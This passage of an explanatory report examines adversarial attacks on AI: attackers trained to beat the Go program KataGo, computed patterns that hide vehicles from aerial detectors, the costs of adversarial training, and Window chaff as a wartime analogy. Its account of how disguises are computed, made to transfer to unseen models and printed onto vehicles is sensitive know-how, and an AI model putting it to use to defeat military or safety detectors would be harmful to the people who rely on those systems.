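| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

In every round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But the ninth attacker won 59% of games against the final version of KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Over the whole experiment, the attacker's training used 18 times as much computing as KataGo's.

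The researchers let KataGo search more as each attacker improved, so the last column shows how far each attacker got. The first two attackers reached 1,024 visits with 238 and 439 GPU-days of training, while the ninth needed 1,005 to reach 512. This suggests that a strong attack came to require at least two to four times as much training. The estimate is rough, since Tseng and colleagues had no consistent rule for when to stop and believe they wasted about 420 GPU-days in round 4 on an unhelpful training schedule. They also suspect the attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 got stuck refining a poor attack, so the low figures for those rounds don't prove that KataGo was safer.

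The researchers trained two more attackers directly against the final version, to test it against opponents that had not taken part in the nine rounds. At 512 visits, these won 81% and 91% of games. One was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original attacker had needed to beat the unhardened program. But at 4,096 visits the two won only 4% and 5%, and their training had stalled. Further training might not have helped, although the original attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before suddenly improving.

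The nine rounds therefore gave KataGo some lasting protection, mostly when it could search deeply, though this protection weakened as new attackers appeared. The hardened program also became worse at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits for each side, the original unhardened version won 66% of their games.

### Old weaknesses and new ones

A reader of the researchers' earlier article, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, suggested that patching KataGo might only move the weakness elsewhere. If patching created new weaknesses, it could backfire by exposing the program to attacks that would have failed against the old version.

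The nine-round experiment suggests that the later attacks exploited weaknesses KataGo already had. Any attacker that could beat one version could also beat the earlier ones. The attacker that used the gift attack won mainly against recent versions, but after the researchers reported it, KataGo's developer examined older networks and found that they misjudged the same positions. That attacker had probably specialised in the version it trained against.

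### A different kind of network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. A ring of stones can stretch across much of the board, so this design was an obvious possible cause of the weakness. Transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, can compare distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program from scratch, using 563 GPU-days. By their estimate, it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

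The original attacker, which had not trained against the transformer program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After about 410 more GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. This shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. It doesn't show that a well-trained transformer could be beaten with little computing, because the attacker had used more than four times as much in total as the transformer program. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program only plays an opponent with the same blind spots.

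Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the two designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) and got better results. They trained a mixed network and a purely convolutional one on a million human games, then had both play the original attacker from 24 positions in which a ring had begun to form. Over 720 games, the attacker beat the convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed one 24% of the time. The mixed network was also the stronger player in ordinary games. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it, and both kinds of hardened KataGo had looked safe until somebody trained new attackers against them.

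As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a strong Go program that withstands newly trained attackers. Tseng and colleagues think a program could become fully robust by training against enough different attacks, but this would require a much more efficient way to generate them. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while the attacker does. That approach worked best when Tsingenopoulos and colleagues defended image classifiers.

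### From the board to the road

An opposing army would find this kind of search much harder. Tseng and colleagues' training settings imply that even the new attacker that took the least computation to train learned from about 24 million positions, or something like 100,000 games. An army that sent 50 trucks a day past a targeting classifier would need more than five years to make 100,000 passes. The Go attackers could also run a copy of KataGo's network, which an army could do only if it captured the classifier or knew which public model the operator had built on. A stone on the board also gives the network the same input every time, whereas paint on a truck does not give a classifier the same input on every pass.

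Pelrine's games suggest that an attacker can get round some of these limits, because the demanding search has to succeed only once if people can understand the result and repeat it. An army that found a weakness in one classifier, perhaps by testing a similar model, could teach its crews the principle and let them adapt it. The same disguise probably would not work unchanged against another classifier, since the attacking program won few games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

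Repairing KataGo against a known attack took an average of 31 GPU-days per round, compared with 568 to develop the next attack, so a military operator that sees a disguise early may be able to retrain its classifier faster than the opponent can find another. But KataGo's developers had a complete record of every lost game, and a military operator may have no record of the trucks its classifier misses. An operator that wants to prepare in advance has to invent the disguises itself. In the nine-round experiment, training attackers took 94% of the computing used to produce the final hardened version.

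Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because a robust program should have been relatively easy to build for it. KataGo is far better than any human, and an attacker can only make legal moves. A targeting classifier is not far better than human observers, and an enemy can alter a truck in a practically unlimited number of ways. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform once the enemy starts looking for mistakes.

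Hardening could also make a classifier worse at finding undisguised trucks, as it made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. Suppose hardening raises the hit rate on disguised trucks from 20% to 50% but lowers the hit rate on undisguised ones from 90% to 80%. The operator then finds more trucks overall only if more than a quarter of them are disguised.

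## Patterns computed to hide objects from image detectors

Someone who has a copy of an image classifier, or of a similar one, can compute a disguise against it without field trials. The disguise is usually a colourful pattern that an opponent could print and lay on a vehicle. Engineers can make a classifier more resistant to such patterns, but this usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Doing so is therefore worthwhile only if opponents would use computed patterns, and researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, have argued that ordinary concealment would often serve them better.

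### How a computed change misleads a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker usually works out the alteration from gradients, which show how much the model's score would rise or fall if a pixel became slightly brighter. Engineers also use gradients in training to adjust the network's internal numbers, but the attacker keeps those numbers fixed and adjusts the picture.

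Tiny changes can have a large effect because a picture has so many pixels. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by one unit of brightness, always in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 100. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only about 1, because most of them cancel out. Brightness is usually measured from 0 to 255, so a person wouldn't notice either change.

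Real networks are more complicated but fail in a similar way. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces an early example in which faint noise added to a photograph of a school bus made a network label it an ostrich.

### Why a pattern can work on a model its maker never saw

An attacker without a copy of the classifier can compute a pattern on a substitute, or surrogate model, then try it on the real one. Researchers call this transfer. It often works because networks trained for the same task on similar pictures tend to rely on similar features.

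However, a pattern computed to fool one detector does not reliably fool another. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, describe earlier work on two widely used detectors, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. Patterns computed on either one worked poorly on the other, although both sets worked well on a third type of detector.

In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to patterns that depend on the quirks of a single model. They computed patterns on several models at once and found that the variety of models mattered more than the number. Patterns computed on two closely related models transferred to other models much less well than patterns computed on two dissimilar ones, and adding a fifth model to four helped very little. A classifier that relies on unusual features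 should therefore be harder to attack with patterns computed on public models than one built in the standard way.

### MIT's turtle

A pattern also has to still work after it is printed and photographed. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and early adversarial examples often stopped working when someone photographed them from a different angle.

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues at MIT showed that this weakness could be overcome. They computed surface patterns to mislead a classifier on average across many simulated views, lighting conditions and printing errors. They then 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. They picked both false labels at random.

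The researchers photographed each object 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 photographs and labelled it correctly in ten. It had correctly labelled the same objects without the patterns. A pattern that has to work under more varied conditions generally needs a more visible change to the surface.

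The turtle became a standard warning about military AI. Hava Siegelmann, who managed a DARPA programme on such attacks, said in MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) that they could be devastating in war because people cannot identify them. But the turtle's makers had full access to the classifier, and they wanted it to detect a weapon that wasn't there. An army hiding a truck wants the software to detect nothing in images taken from the air.

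### RAND's scenario and the value of secrecy

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined that problem for RAND in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In their scenario, the US military uses cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable asset that the enemy wants to hide. Software screens each feed and combines the results, and people review whatever it flags. The study left out decoys and assumed that the enemy must alter the physical scene or the transmitted signal, since an enemy who had broken into the computer network could do more destructive things than alter pixels.

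The researchers first measured how well secrecy protects a classifier. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and attacked it with five different levels of knowledge about it.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the classifier | 8% |
| The training data and the design, but not the finished classifier | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
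| The design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

The network labelled 73% of images correctly without an attack and 18% under attack. Random guessing would get 10%, so even an attacker who knew almost nothing made the classifier nearly useless. Blurring the attacker's training images raised accuracy under attack only to 20%. The test favoured the attacker, though, because he could change every pixel. The researchers also suggest that CIFAR-10 images are so uniform that the attacker's stand-in network may have closely resembled the real one.

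Two attempts to add protection had serious drawbacks. The first divided the training data among three classifiers and kept two in reserve in case the enemy stole the first. Each classifier had less data to learn from and scored only 10% to 12% when attacked by someone with no inside knowledge, compared with 18% for a single classifier trained on all the data. The second attempt scrambled the pixels in a way the attacker could not copy, which made attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 20%.

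### A Jeep under a drone

Zhang and colleagues' outdoor test of the attack showed the difficulties an enemy would face. They placed printed patterns on a Jeep and on the ground along its route, then drove it around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They ran the video through three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images. Detection is harder than classifying single images because a detector must first find the objects in a scene and draw a box around each.

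The researchers gave the attacker every advantage, including complete knowledge of the detectors. When they inserted the patterns digitally into the detectors' own image sets, detection fell almost to zero. On the real Jeep, the patterns interfered with the detectors only up to about 100 feet, because above that height the camera could not capture them clearly. Even at 100 feet, the detectors in the study's examples drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one, and an analyst who looked at either box would still have found the Jeep.

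The researchers argued from these flights that a pattern might have to be as large as a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances, and so could hide only something that rarely moved. They also calculated that a pattern that worked in 99% of video frames would still expose a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds, since video has 30 frames a second and one in 100 would show the vehicle. They acknowledge that this calculation assumes errors in successive frames are independent. But frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will usually work in the next. The gaps between detections could therefore be much longer than 3.3 seconds, although a change of angle might then expose the vehicle for many frames in a row.

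The height limit also depends on the camera. A pattern stops working when it covers too few pixels, which happens at a shorter distance with a wide-angle lens than with a telephoto one. RAND's argument is therefore strongest for wide views from high altitude and weaker for a small drone that dives on its target, because the drone's camera gets close enough to resolve the pattern.

### Radar, voices and ordinary methods

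Zhang and colleagues concluded that computed patterns threaten military systems less than academic papers imply, and that simpler methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. They based the second conclusion partly on argument and partly on tests on radar and voice recordings. They did not compare a computed pattern on the Jeep with a net, a tarpaulin or plain paint.

For radar, they simulated corner reflectors, simple metal shapes that send back a bright echo. The detector scored 57 on mean average precision, a 0-to-100 measure of how well a detector finds and labels objects. Reflectors placed at the centre of vehicles lowered the score to 32. After the researchers retrained the detector on images that included reflectors, it scored 56. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect. The researchers added that bright echoes might prompt the operator to send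 a camera. Emitters that transmit false radar signals could deceive people as well as software, so an enemy who had them would gain nothing by trying to deceive only the software.

The voice test did compare a computed attack with crude ones. A program that identifies speakers from Mandarin recordings was right 82% of the time on clean recordings. Its accuracy fell to 75% when the recordings were made quieter, 70% under the computed attack, 56% with added static, and 32% at a lower sampling rate.

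This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested the computed attack on a program that identifies speakers, though it had been designed to mislead one that turns speech into text. An attack designed for the speaker-identification program might have done better. The voice test shows that crude interference can disrupt software, but it is little evidence of how a computed pattern would compare with a net over a truck.

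The researchers also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the published examples were hand-picked. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories wrote in 2025 that such academic attacks "may fail in real-world situations", but they cite RAND for this, so their statement adds little independent support.

### Tests in which patterns worked better

Du and colleagues obtained stronger results in Australia before RAND published its study. They printed patterns about the size of a car roof, and longer strips to lay around a car. They photographed real cars from a building at a height of 40 metres (about 130 feet) and from a drone at 60 metres (about 200 feet). Both heights are above the limit that RAND found for its Jeep.

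The detector gives each possible object a confidence score between 0 and 1, with a detection threshold of 0.5. In the reported examples, roof patterns lowered the scores of two parked cars from above 0.9 to 0.32 and 0.40, and strips on the ground lowered another car's score from 0.91 to 0.29, all below the threshold.

The effect varied widely across the whole test, according to measurements reprinted in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026). With a roof pattern, cars on the street kept between 20% and 34% of their original score, on average, depending on the light, the car and whether it was moving. In the car park, they kept between 21% and 75%. A car that starts at 0.9 and keeps 75% still scores about 0.68, above the threshold. Strips on the ground were less reliable than roof patterns, probably because small placement errors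 and changes in viewpoint affect them more.

Du and colleagues had two advantages that an army would rarely have. They knew the detector completely, and they computed each pattern from photographs of the same street or car park where they tested it. RAND's attacker also knew the detectors, but its Jeep drove through terrain that two of the three detectors had not been trained on.

More recent work has focused on covering the entire vehicle and on fooling detectors the attacker has never seen. Liu, Wang and colleagues printed a full-body pattern on film, wrapped it around a 1:18 scale model car, and photographed it from different angles and distances and in different surroundings. The pattern succeeded 66% of the time against the detectors they had used to compute it. Against other detectors, it succeeded 73% of the time for convolutional networks and 71% for transformers. These rates were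 about ten percentage points lower than in simulation.

Using a detector the attacker had not seen therefore gave no protection in this test, perhaps because the detectors used to compute the patterns happened to be the more robust ones. But the test used publicly available research detectors, and filming a model car does not reproduce the haze and distance between an aircraft and a real car. Hiding from a military classifier that also used heat or radar would be a different problem.

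*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, published in 2026, reports that computed camouflage lowered average precision by at least 47.1% on detectors that had not been used to design it. That test used digital images. In a smaller physical test, the researchers projected the camouflage onto model vehicles, and the detector's confidence again fell.

*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) compares four patterns from earlier papers under different light and weather. Average precision for detecting a plain car was 89.6. The weakest pattern lowered this only to 86.5, while the strongest lowered it to 40.2. The paper also reports that distance blurs a pattern's details and that fog and rain can obscure them. Computed patterns thus range from designs that barely work to designs that work most of the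 time, and RAND's trial on the Jeep used one method of making them.

### How much the computing adds

A pattern on a car roof also covers the roof, and this alone may confuse a detector. Woo and Lee separated this effect from that of the computed design by inserting computed and random patterns of the same size into aerial photographs. Without any pattern, their detector had a mean average precision of 56.2.

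| Where the pattern lay | Computed pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| Around the car | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Along two sides of the car | 10.9 | 39.7 |

On the car's roof, the random pattern caused 72% as much loss as the computed one. Beside the car, where the pattern covered none of the vehicle, the random one caused only 37% as much. The advantage of computing the pattern looks larger in the detector's confidence scores, which the computed roof pattern lowered by 73% on average and the random one by 29%. Without any pattern, simulated bad weather reduced average precision from 56.2 to 34.2.

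These figures partly support RAND. An army that covers its roofs might get much of the benefit without knowing anything about the classifier, and it would not need to recompute a plain cover whenever the operator changed models. However, a random pattern inserted in a photograph is only a rough substitute for real netting or paint. The experiment also did not compare the costs of the disguises. Most of the work in a computed pattern is designing it, after which an army can print copies for a whole fleet.

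### Adversarial training and what it costs

The standard refinement against this threat is adversarial training, the method that researchers used to harden image classifiers and KataGo. For every training image, the engineers search for the small change that most increases the classifier's error, and then train on the result. If θ stands for the classifier's internal numbers, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for a change no larger than ε, the aim is to find

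min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Each adjustment to the classifier changes which alterations are most harmful, so the inner search has to be repeated throughout training. If the search takes seven steps per image, training takes roughly eight times as much computing as usual.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established the method of hardening networks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 8 units out of 255. An ordinary network labelled 95.2% of clean images correctly but only 3.5% of attacked ones. Hardening lowered accuracy on clean images to 87.3% and raised accuracy on attacked ones to 45.8%.

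Progress since then has been slow compared with the rest of image recognition. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised accuracy under the same kind of attack to 74%, when the best ordinary classifiers labelled nearly all clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. They predicted that more computing would raise accuracy under attack to about 90% at most, and estimated a similar ceiling for people, because some attacked images no longer look like their original label.

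Many other defences failed soon after publication. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Carlini, Wagner and Athalye, one of the turtle's makers, report testing nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. They defeated six completely and one partly. Those seven had worked mainly by making the gradients hard to use, which stopped standard attacks without removing the classifier's errors. The two they did not defeat both relied on adversarial training.

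Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The designers had already tried to test these defences against attacks designed to defeat them. A good result in the designers' own test is therefore weak evidence that a defence will last, as it was for each hardened version of KataGo.

### Hardening against the wrong response

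Hardening raises overall accuracy only if more than about 16% of the images carry a computed attack. This is a rough estimate based on figures from Madry and colleagues, in which hardening gains 42.3 points on attacked images and loses 7.9 points on the rest. If s is the share of images attacked, the gain outweighs the loss when 42.3s is greater than 7.9(1 − s).

If RAND is right and opponents mostly use nets, smoke, paint and darkness, the true share could be close to zero. The operator would then have done extra training and lost up to 8 points of accuracy to stop a disguise that almost no opponent uses. The hardening would not help much against the common disguises, because it prepares a classifier for tiny changes to every pixel, and a net changes the vehicle's whole appearance. It also doesn't prepare the classifier for a printed roof pattern, which changes a small area completely. Engineers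 can train against patches specifically, but that relies on an even narrower guess about what the enemy will do.

The 16% estimate comes from small photographs of animals and vehicles, so it should not be applied to a real targeting classifier. Better methods have also reduced the loss in ordinary accuracy since 2017. But the operator still has to judge how often the opponent will use the response that the refinement is meant to stop. RAND's judgement is based on one Jeep, simulated radar and a comparison of voice attacks, and newer tests on unseen models make it less well supported than it was in 2022.

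An operator can reduce its dependence on that judgement by choosing refinements that work against several disguises. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining cameras with other sensors, which a printed pattern does not affect, and analysing each image at several scales. A computed pattern loses most of its value once the operator has examples of it, so they also recommend a support team that can recognise an attack and retrain the classifier quickly. But attacks that hide objects are hard to notice.

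Combining sensors helps only if the software combines them well. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, but its software changed its classification of the woman at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before impact. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. A targeting system with the same fault could lose useful evidence from its other sensors when a disguise confuses one of them.

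## Radar and chaff over Germany, 1942 to 1944

A trial with a Jeep or a model car covers one exchange between a disguise and a detector, while real contests last for years. Current contests are secret and unfinished, but Second World War records let historians follow the whole contest between the bombers of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) and German air defence radar. Britain was the opponent and Germany the operator, whose radar and the people reading its screens did the job of a targeting classifier. Britain's best countermeasure was "Window", strips of metallised paper, now called chaff, that filled the screens with false echoes. Britain had Window ready in April 1942 but held it back until July 1943 for fear that Germany would copy it.

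### How the radar worked and how foil defeated it

A radar sends out short pulses of radio waves and times their echoes. An echo that returns after 100 millionths of a second comes from an object 15 km away, because the pulse covers 30 km there and back in that time.

German gunners and searchlight crews aimed with a radar called Würzburg, which also guided night fighters. Germany divided the bombers' approach routes into zones. In each zone, a controller followed a bomber with one Würzburg and a fighter with another, and directed the fighter by radio until the fighter's own radar, Lichtenstein, picked up the bomber. Each controller could direct only one interception at a time. From May 1942 the RAF exploited this by sending its bombers close together through a few zones, in a "bomber stream".

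A metal strip half as long as a radar's wavelength strongly reflects its pulses. For Würzburg, that length was about 27 cm. A bundle of strips spread into a cloud that looked like an aircraft on the screen, and the strips fell so slowly that the clouds from hundreds of bombers merged. The radar still received the bombers' own echoes, but its operators could not pick them out. In effect, Window raised the false alarm rate until the radar's detections were useless.

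The British used a probe to learn the frequencies of Lichtenstein, the German night fighters' radar, according to the Government of Canada's *The Bomber War*, part of an official history. At first they sent lone aircraft with listening equipment, but the Germans guessed their purpose and left them alone. In December 1942 a bomber flew with the stream almost to Frankfurt and then turned away, pretending to be a straggler. A night fighter attacked it and wounded four of the crew, but the wireless operator sent home details of the fighter's radar. Lichtenstein worked in the same frequency range as Würzburg, so chaff strips of one length could disrupt guns, searchlights, ground controllers and fighters together. Luttwak warned that uniform equipment can have this kind of shared weakness.

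### Sixteen months of delay

Webster and Frankland (1961), in *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, the British official history, use meeting minutes to trace the delay in using Window. The Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then pointed out that the strips would disrupt the radar in fighters as well as the radar that aimed guns. The chiefs withdrew their approval because German bombers could use the same strips against British night fighters.

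Germany had developed its own strips, called Düppel, but had not used them (Northlincsweb, *The Introduction of Window*). According to MiGFlug's *Germany's Radar Wall Against the Night Bombers*, a commercial blog post, both sides held back because each feared that the other would copy the strips.

Window became common gossip in the RAF and even inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. By October 1942, British intelligence considered it "certain" that the Germans understood the principle. Withholding Window could no longer keep the idea from the Germans, but it still gave them a reason not to use their own version.

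Britain gained less by withholding Window as the German bomber force shrank. Between 1 April and 14 July 1943, Britain lost 858 bombers and Germany lost 27. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, worked from slightly different figures and estimated that Window would have saved 230 British bombers and 16 German ones. The chiefs still waited until Allied troops had landed in Sicily. On 15 July the minister responsible for civil defence still objected, and Churchill personally took responsibility for going ahead.

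The danger turned out to be small. Webster and Frankland found that Germany made little effective use of its own strips afterwards, either against England or in the Mediterranean.

### Bomber losses before and after

On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg, and each crew dropped a bundle of chaff strips every minute on the way in and out. German searchlights "waved aimlessly in all directions", according to *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, a chapter of the RAF's official narrative. The German controllers had to tell their fighter pilots that they could not help them, according to *New Zealanders with the Royal Air Force (Vol. II)*. Twelve of the 791 bombers did not return.

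The table shows losses on major raids. The figures up to November 1943 are from Webster and Frankland or calculated from their totals. Those for the following winter are the commonly published ones.

| Raids | Aircraft sent | Aircraft lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr campaign, March to July 1943 | 18,506 | 872 | 4.7% |
| First Hamburg raid with Window | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| All four Hamburg raids, 24 July to 3 August | 3,095 | 86 | 2.8% |
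| Other raids on Germany until 18 November | 13,926 | 609 | 4.4% |
| Three of these, on Berlin, August and September | about 1,700 | 123 | 7.2% |
| Raids from mid-November 1943 to March 1944 | about 20,000 | over 1,000 | about 5% |
| Nuremberg, 30 March 1944 | 795 | 95 | 12% |

Window interrupted a rise in losses, which had averaged 4.1% in 1942, according to *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, and reached 5.4% on major raids in June 1943, according to the Government of Canada. But even at Hamburg the loss rate rose with each raid, from 1.5% to 2.2%, 3.5% and then 4%.

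### How Germany adapted

German defenders realised what the strips were during a raid on Essen on 25 July, one night after the RAF first used them. By 27 July their controllers had stopped trying to guide fighters to individual bombers and instead broadcast a running commentary on the course and height of the whole stream, while the pilots searched for bombers by eye. Webster and Frankland estimate that two nights later night fighters made nearly 100 interceptions.

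Germany also made more use of Wild Boar, in which fighters roamed freely over the target and looked for bombers lit by searchlights, flares and burning buildings. Many were single-engined day fighters with no radar for Window to disrupt. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* quotes a German airman recalling a raid on Berlin, who said, "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night." His crew saw about 20 bombers in a short time.

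On 23 August the commentary named Berlin as the likely target more than an hour before the bombing was due to begin. The RAF lost 56 of 727 aircraft that night, and fighters probably shot down at least 33 of them. Stragglers, who had left the protection of the Window cloud, also suffered heavy losses.

Over the autumn and winter, engineers added circuits to Würzburg that detected movement, because a bomber flies at hundreds of kilometres an hour while foil drifts with the wind. Night fighters also received a new radar, the SN-2. Its wavelength was more than three metres, so the short strips had little effect on it. The British didn't learn how it worked until July 1944, when a German crew landed at an English airfield by mistake. They then produced longer strips to disrupt it.

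Window therefore lost much of its protective effect within a month, and a new radar later weakened what remained. The guns took longer to recover than the fighters. The share of bombers that came home damaged, mostly by gunfire, fell from 11.5% in the Ruhr campaign to 6.6% between late July and mid-November, though many of the later targets had fewer guns.

### Did Window make matters worse?

By the winter, Bomber Command was losing a larger share of its aircraft than before it had Window. Window may have backfired by forcing Germany to replace a rigid system with one that could bring many fighters against the bomber stream at once, but the higher loss rate alone does not establish this.

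But Germany was already trying out Wild Boar tactics with single-engined fighters on 3 July, three weeks before the first Hamburg raid. The bomber stream was overloading the zones by then. The German night fighter force was also growing, and longer nights allowed the RAF to attack more distant cities, which gave fighters more time to find the bombers. On the Nuremberg raid, the bombers flew a straight leg of more than 200 miles under a bright moon, without the cloud their commanders had hoped would hide them, so many would have been in danger whatever radar the Germans had.

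Webster and Frankland have no doubt that losses over Berlin would have been higher still without Window. The losses of Mosquitoes on independent missions support this view. These fast light bombers flew too far apart for clouds of foil to hide them, and their loss rate rose in the months when the heavy bombers' rate fell. The defences were apparently becoming more dangerous to aircraft that Window did not protect.

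Comparing raids on the same city is less encouraging. The RAF lost 2.3% and 6.4% of its bombers in two attacks on Berlin in March 1943, before it introduced Window, and between 6.3% and 7.7% in the three attacks that followed the introduction. These figures fit either explanation, because both the German defences and Window's effect on them were changing. There is good evidence that Window's effect decayed, but nobody can say how quickly Germany would have reorganised if Window had stayed secret.

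### When to use a secret

A countermeasure like Window has a useful life that begins when the enemy first sees it. Holding it back saves it for a time when it may be more useful, as long as the enemy doesn't discover it or make it obsolete first.

Invented figures can illustrate the choice between using a countermeasure now and holding it back. Suppose it saves 2% of sorties for three months after its first use and nothing after that. An air force flying 3,000 sorties a month saves 180 aircraft by using it now. If the air force waits a year, until it flies 5,000 sorties a month, it saves 300. But suppose there is also a 5% chance each month that the enemy changes its radar and makes the countermeasure useless. After a year, the chance that it still works is 54%, so the expected saving is 162 aircraft. Waiting is worthwhile only if the air force reaches 5,000 sorties a month within about ten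 months.

Bomber Command grew from just over 500 aircraft ready with crews on an average day at the beginning of 1943 to 974 by March 1944. Waiting also let the RAF use Window when German industry was less able to respond. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, General Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the German night fighters, thought after the war that the British had timed it exactly right, because German factories could have built enough radars resistant to Window earlier but were too busy by July 1943. Kammhuber had an interest in blaming the factories rather than his own system, which Window had paralysed.

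The Chiefs of Staff estimated that using Window from 1 April 1943 would have saved 286 bombers by mid-July. That is exactly a third of the 858 lost, so Window would have had to keep saving a third of the bombers otherwise lost for three and a half months. When the RAF did use Window, its protection weakened badly within a month. Between 24 July and 18 November, the RAF lost 107 fewer bombers than it would have lost at the Ruhr campaign's rate. The real saving was probably larger, since losses had been rising, but the chiefs' figure still looks too high. An earlier start would also have given Germany time to adapt before Hamburg.

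The case for using Window in the spring of 1943 is nevertheless strong. Germany already understood it and had few bombers left that could use it, so Britain was protecting very little by waiting. The case was weaker in April 1942, when Bomber Command was smaller and Germany could have made more use of it.

### Wartime reserve modes

Armed forces now plan for this choice when they design equipment, by including wartime reserve modes. These are ways of operating a radar, radio, jammer or weapon that the owner keeps for war, because an enemy who knew about them in advance could neutralise them. A radar might use one set of frequencies and pulse patterns in exercises and leave another unused until war, because foreign ships and aircraft routinely record the signals they hear in peacetime.

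The operator of a targeting classifier could similarly keep a second model that relies on different features, and switch to it at the start of an offensive, when the opponent has least time to work out a new disguise. This would exploit the delay in the enemy's reaction that Luttwak's argument for surprise depends on.

The drawback of keeping a mode unused is that its owner does not know how well it works against the enemy. After a year of waiting, Window still had uncorrected faults. In April 1943, attendees at an Air Ministry meeting learned that factories were making too few strips and making them the wrong size. An automatic launcher was still 18 months away, so a crew member would have to drop the bundles by hand, which was almost a full-time job.

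Trials at home can reveal faults like these, but with every trial more people learn the secret. Trials also can't show how quickly the enemy will respond. Nothing in the British trials indicated that German controllers would have a workable substitute within days.

### People at the screens

The German defenders could see at once that something was wrong, because their screens showed thousands of aircraft where there could only be hundreds. They then changed their whole method of fighting. The operator of a learned classifier may lack this advantage, because there is no such warning when the classifier misses a truck.

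Window was also easier for an enemy to discover than a refined classifier is. Anyone could pick the strips up off the ground, but an opponent has to infer a change in software from which of its trucks are attacked. A classifier's advantage could therefore last longer than Window's. But Germany needed new hardware to escape the strips, because a radar built for one wavelength cannot easily move to another. An operator can retrain a classifier without replacing the camera.

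A reserve classifier is also easier to test than a reserve radar mode, because a radar has to transmit and the enemy can detect the signal. A classifier that analyses video reveals nothing to the enemy until someone acts on its labels, so an operator can run a reserve model on real footage from the front and compare its labels with those of human analysts. This would show how well the model recognises the enemy's current vehicles and disguises, but not which new disguises the enemy will adopt once strikes are based on the model's labels.

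## Painted trucks and decoy drones in Ukraine

Photographs of Russian trucks painted with stripes, apparently to confuse the software on Ukrainian drones, began to appear on social media in late May 2026. Outsiders have little except photographs and expert opinion to judge whether the paint works, whereas historians of Window, the Second World War radar countermeasure, can count the bombers that returned.

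### The campaign against supply trucks

In the spring of 2026, Ukraine stepped up its "middle strike" campaign against Russian supplies up to 200 km behind the front. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced on 5 May that Ukraine had quadrupled its strikes at these distances, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a reprint of a France 24 report. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian article that draws on *The Telegraph*. The real number was probably higher, since such groups can count only strikes that leave public evidence.

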